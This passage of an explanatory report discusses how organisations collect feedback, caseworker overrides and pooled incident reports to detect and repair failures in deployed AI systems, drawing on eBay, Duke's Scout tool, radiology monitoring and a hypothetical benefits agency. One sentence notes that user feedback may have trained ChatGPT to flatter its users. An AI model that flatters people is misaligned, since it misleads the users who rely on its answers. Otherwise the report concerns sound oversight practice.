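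The forms always offered options for poor quality, but only sometimes for the most serious problems, such as harm, bias or offensive content. Most products also didn't explain who would read the feedback or how the company would use it. When they did, users usually saw the explanation only after they had clicked thumbs up or down, and the product might already have sent their vote by then.

The team designed a new form and tested it with 13 eBay users, who imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong and showed how they would tell the company. People with an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs-down. Some of those with a more serious problem thought the thumbs were just for voting, so they looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. A company that counts only thumbs-downs may therefore miss some of the more serious problems.

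Frik and colleagues recommend visible, labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons just below the answer, a short list of common problems, a comment box and a separate "Report a problem" link. They also suggest the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", because participants doubted they could judge whether something broke the law. Tentative labels would also help at the benefits agency, where a caseworker can easily say that an answer "may be out of date" but might hesitate to tick "legally incorrect".

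The study is useful for identifying design faults, but it is weak evidence of how much fixing them would help. The products were free, popular and in English, and all the expert raters worked for eBay, as did two of the four authors. The 13 users, aged 36 to 70, responded to imaginary problems while a researcher watched. The study did not measure whether the new form would bring in more reports of real failures.

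### From a report to a repair

A report is useful only if someone can work out what happened. The form should automatically attach the question, the answer, the software version and the documents the system used, so that the user only has to say what was wrong. Most of the eBay participants thought a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother to attach one. One disliked the idea of the company receiving a record of the session. A benefits agency would have more reason to be careful because its files contain medical and financial details, so it should limit who can open the reports.

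Duke University's health system in North Carolina uses Scout, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's file and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Duke logs each use of the tasks that users save and reuse, along with the response, its citations and any feedback. The team at first relied on informal channels for error reports, but these became too slow for sorting problems as use grew. The team added a reporting form inside the tool before opening Scout to the whole health system in July 2026.

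Someone then has to decide which reports to read first. It makes sense to judge them by how much harm the failure could do, whether anyone can undo that harm, and whether the failure is probably still happening. The agency might examine any report of a wrongly stopped payment the same day and leave complaints about the chatbot's tone until the end of the week. The number of complaints is an unreliable guide, since the severe WeChat fault drew only 15 messages.

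The next step is to check whether the output was wrong, which may take an expert. In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout task that drafts hospital discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors record doses could spot the mistake. A help-desk assistant might well have closed a report about such a summary as unfounded.

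If the output was wrong, the agency should search for similar cases before it closes the report. Duke's logs let its team identify users a defect may have affected. The benefits agency could list every refusal involving a weekly payslip since the last update, recheck them and pay the people it had wrongly refused, including those who never complained. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the Australian government accepted the tribunal's rulings in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

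Duke's team also extended its fix for the dose problem beyond the case in which the clinicians found it. It told the software to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. The team added this rule to the task under test, then to the saved version, and finally to Scout's general instructions, which cover all users. After another defect, which could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence, the team added two automatic tests that run before every new release.

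The agency may have to suspend part of the system while it waits for a repair. If the supplier needs three weeks to correct the payslip fault, caseworkers could decide applications that involve weekly wages without the software's recommendation, while the software continues to handle the rest. This takes some staff time but avoids switching off the whole system.

Finally, the agency should tell the person who reported the problem what it found. Some eBay participants doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix anything, and a caseworker who never hears back has good reason to doubt it too. A short reply such as "You were right, and we have corrected 40 other cases" gives her a reason to report the next problem.

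Duke's account is better evidence for keeping good records than for collecting user reports. Testers and clinical evaluators, not people using the reporting form in their daily work, found both defects, and the dose error never reached a patient's chart. Yeh and colleagues, who work for the institute that built Scout, did not have a complete series of incidents, so their study can't show how many problems the form has caught or how quickly the team resolved them.

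### Putting overrides in the same record

In the original example, the agency's caseworkers overrode the system 400 times in a month and were right to do so in 300 cases. Those overrides provide far more evidence than the handful of reports the agency could expect about its chatbot, and they come from work the caseworkers do anyway.

To use a caseworker's correction as feedback, the agency has to record which fact the caseworker changed and why, along with the original recommendation and the software version. A menu with a "no reason" option is likely to fail, judging by the Saudi hospitals where physicians chose such an option in more than a third of overrides. It would be better for the software to log the changed figure automatically and ask one specific question, such as whether the amount, the pay period or the person was wrong.

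If reports, appeals and audit findings go into the same record, the payslip fault might appear in it four times:

| Source | What arrives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A caseworker changes a monthly income from 8,667 to 1,733 and selects "pay period wrong" | The exact mistake and the right figure |
| User report | A caseworker writes that the software keeps getting weekly wages wrong | A suspicion that the mistake recurs |
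| Appeal | A refused applicant encloses her weekly payslip | A case that the caseworker missed |
| Random audit | Experts find the mistake in two of 300 files | A rough estimate of how many files it affects |

The audit suggests the fault affects about 67 of 10,000 files, though the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 240. Each entry needs the application's case number so that nobody counts one error twice when the same file leads to both a report and an appeal.

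Counting overrides by reason can expose a fault that is hard to see in the total. Suppose caseworkers normally select "pay period wrong" ten times a month, but select it 60 times in the month after an update. Total overrides rise only from 400 to 450, which a manager could put down to a busy month, but the sixfold rise in one reason is easy to notice.

The agency can also use overrides to estimate how many errors its caseworkers missed. If caseworkers catch 60 per cent of planted errors, and experts confirm that 300 of the month's overrides were right, the software probably made about 500 errors (300 ÷ 0.6), of which caseworkers missed about 200. The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones.

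But the supplier should not retrain its software on all 400 overrides, because the software would also learn from the caseworkers' 100 mistakes. User feedback may have helped train ChatGPT to flatter its users in a similar way.

### Pooling reports about one system

A rare fault may produce too few reports for any one agency to recognise it. If 100 agencies each use the same software for 10,000 cases a month, a fault that affects one case in 10,000 and is reported 1 per cent of the time will produce about one report a month across all the agencies. Each agency would receive about one report every eight years, but a shared record would contain about 12 after a year, and these might have a detail in common, such as weekly wages.

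Dai and colleagues call this approach *aggregated individual reporting*. People report their own experiences with a particular system, and an organisation analyses the reports together over time and acts when it finds certain patterns. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show that one product has started to misread payslips.

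Two American reporting schemes outside AI show why it matters to analyse reports for patterns. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to their bank or lender, which must respond. This may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in the database. The health agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. During the Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation, and later analysis of reports helped show that the risk was higher mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysing the reports by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

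Patterns in reports can mislead if some groups report more readily than others. One statistical method for detecting unfair treatment therefore assumes a limit on how much reporting rates differ. Suppose people with weekly wages make up 10 per cent of applicants and report errors at most twice as readily as everyone else. If the software treated everyone alike, weekly earners would send at most 18 per cent of the reports (20 ÷ 110). If they send 40 per cent, greater willingness to report can't explain the excess, though chance might. The method uses a test designed for data that arrive continuously, which limits the risk of a false alarm however often someone checks the results. But the conclusion depends on the assumed limit. If weekly earners were six times as likely to report errors, they would be expected to send 40 per cent of the reports even if the software treated everyone alike.

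The provider, a deployer or an outside body could run a feedback scheme. A provider knows when it changed the software and can restore an older version, but it can also define the problem narrowly or keep the findings to itself. A deployer, such as a hospital or benefits agency, can't repair the product, but it can change how its staff use it and press the provider to fix it. An outside body, such as a regulator or charity, has the least technical information but is freest to publish what it finds.

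Outside projects have had mixed success. The Mozilla Foundation collected data from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare, which gathers data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, helped drivers to organise and contributed to legislation. Such projects often depend on grants, and some shut down when the money runs out.

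People who submit reports can also try to manipulate a scheme, for example by flooding it with complaints about a company they dislike. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI systems in mainstream use, so the case for its value in AI still rests largely on argument.

### What radiologists and doctors do now

Radiology departments adopted AI earlier than most workplaces, but even their monitoring was often rudimentary. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing.

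The most common method was to compare the AI's findings by hand with radiologists' written reports afterwards. Its main advantage over feedback is that it covers cases nobody complained about. But if the radiologist saw the AI's finding before writing the report and accepted a mistake, the report will repeat the mistake and the comparison will count it as a success, which departments could easily overlook. A second radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's finding would be a better check, but would cost more.

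Some departments let radiologists flag doubtful cases by saving them to a special folder or scanning a QR code that opened a form. A local specialist with time set aside for the job then reviewed these cases, told colleagues what had gone wrong and passed the findings to the supplier. This process covers many of the steps between reporting a problem and fixing it, but it depends on radiologists remembering to flag cases.

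Several interviewees had found it hard to get colleagues to record errors consistently, even when the screen had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One said of the button, "That's not monitoring, that's alert reporting", because some people press it and others don't, and people press it more often for errors than for normal results. Another pointed out that hospitals buy AI to reduce radiologists' work, and a compulsory click for every scan adds to it. A third had found that staff kept sending feedback if they regularly heard what it had led to, and otherwise went back to their old routine.

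The radiologists also lacked an agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so they didn't always know which problems to report or to whom. One said the supplier had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback. The most common complaint was a lack of time and money, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Chow and colleagues chose them because they had experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. Practice may have improved since 2024. But radiologists with an interest in AI should be more likely than most to monitor it, so the gaps probably don't come from choosing unusually careless departments.

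Published evaluations of AI tools that write up medical consultations have focused on whether doctors save time. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six evaluations of such tools in real use and found that none systematically compared the AI's notes with notes written by people. One author chose the six as illustrations, so other organisations may have made such comparisons, published or unpublished.

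Ekstrom proposes that doctors write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. This should expose omissions particularly well, because doctors record what the note should contain while they still remember the conversation. Doctors should also check the AI's notes closely after complicated or emotional consultations, where an omission could matter most. Patients could answer a few survey questions about how the recording affected their visit. Small practices could send anonymised notes to a professional society for trained reviewers to examine.

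These are sensible proposals, but Ekstrom has not tested them. The side-by-side comparison would also be slow for a doctor working alone. If she writes 100 notes a week and compares five, she will need 60 weeks to reach the 300 required for a reasonable chance of finding failures other than the most common ones. Fifteen doctors pooling their results could reach 300 in four weeks, if they picked the notes at random and not on the days when they had time to spare.
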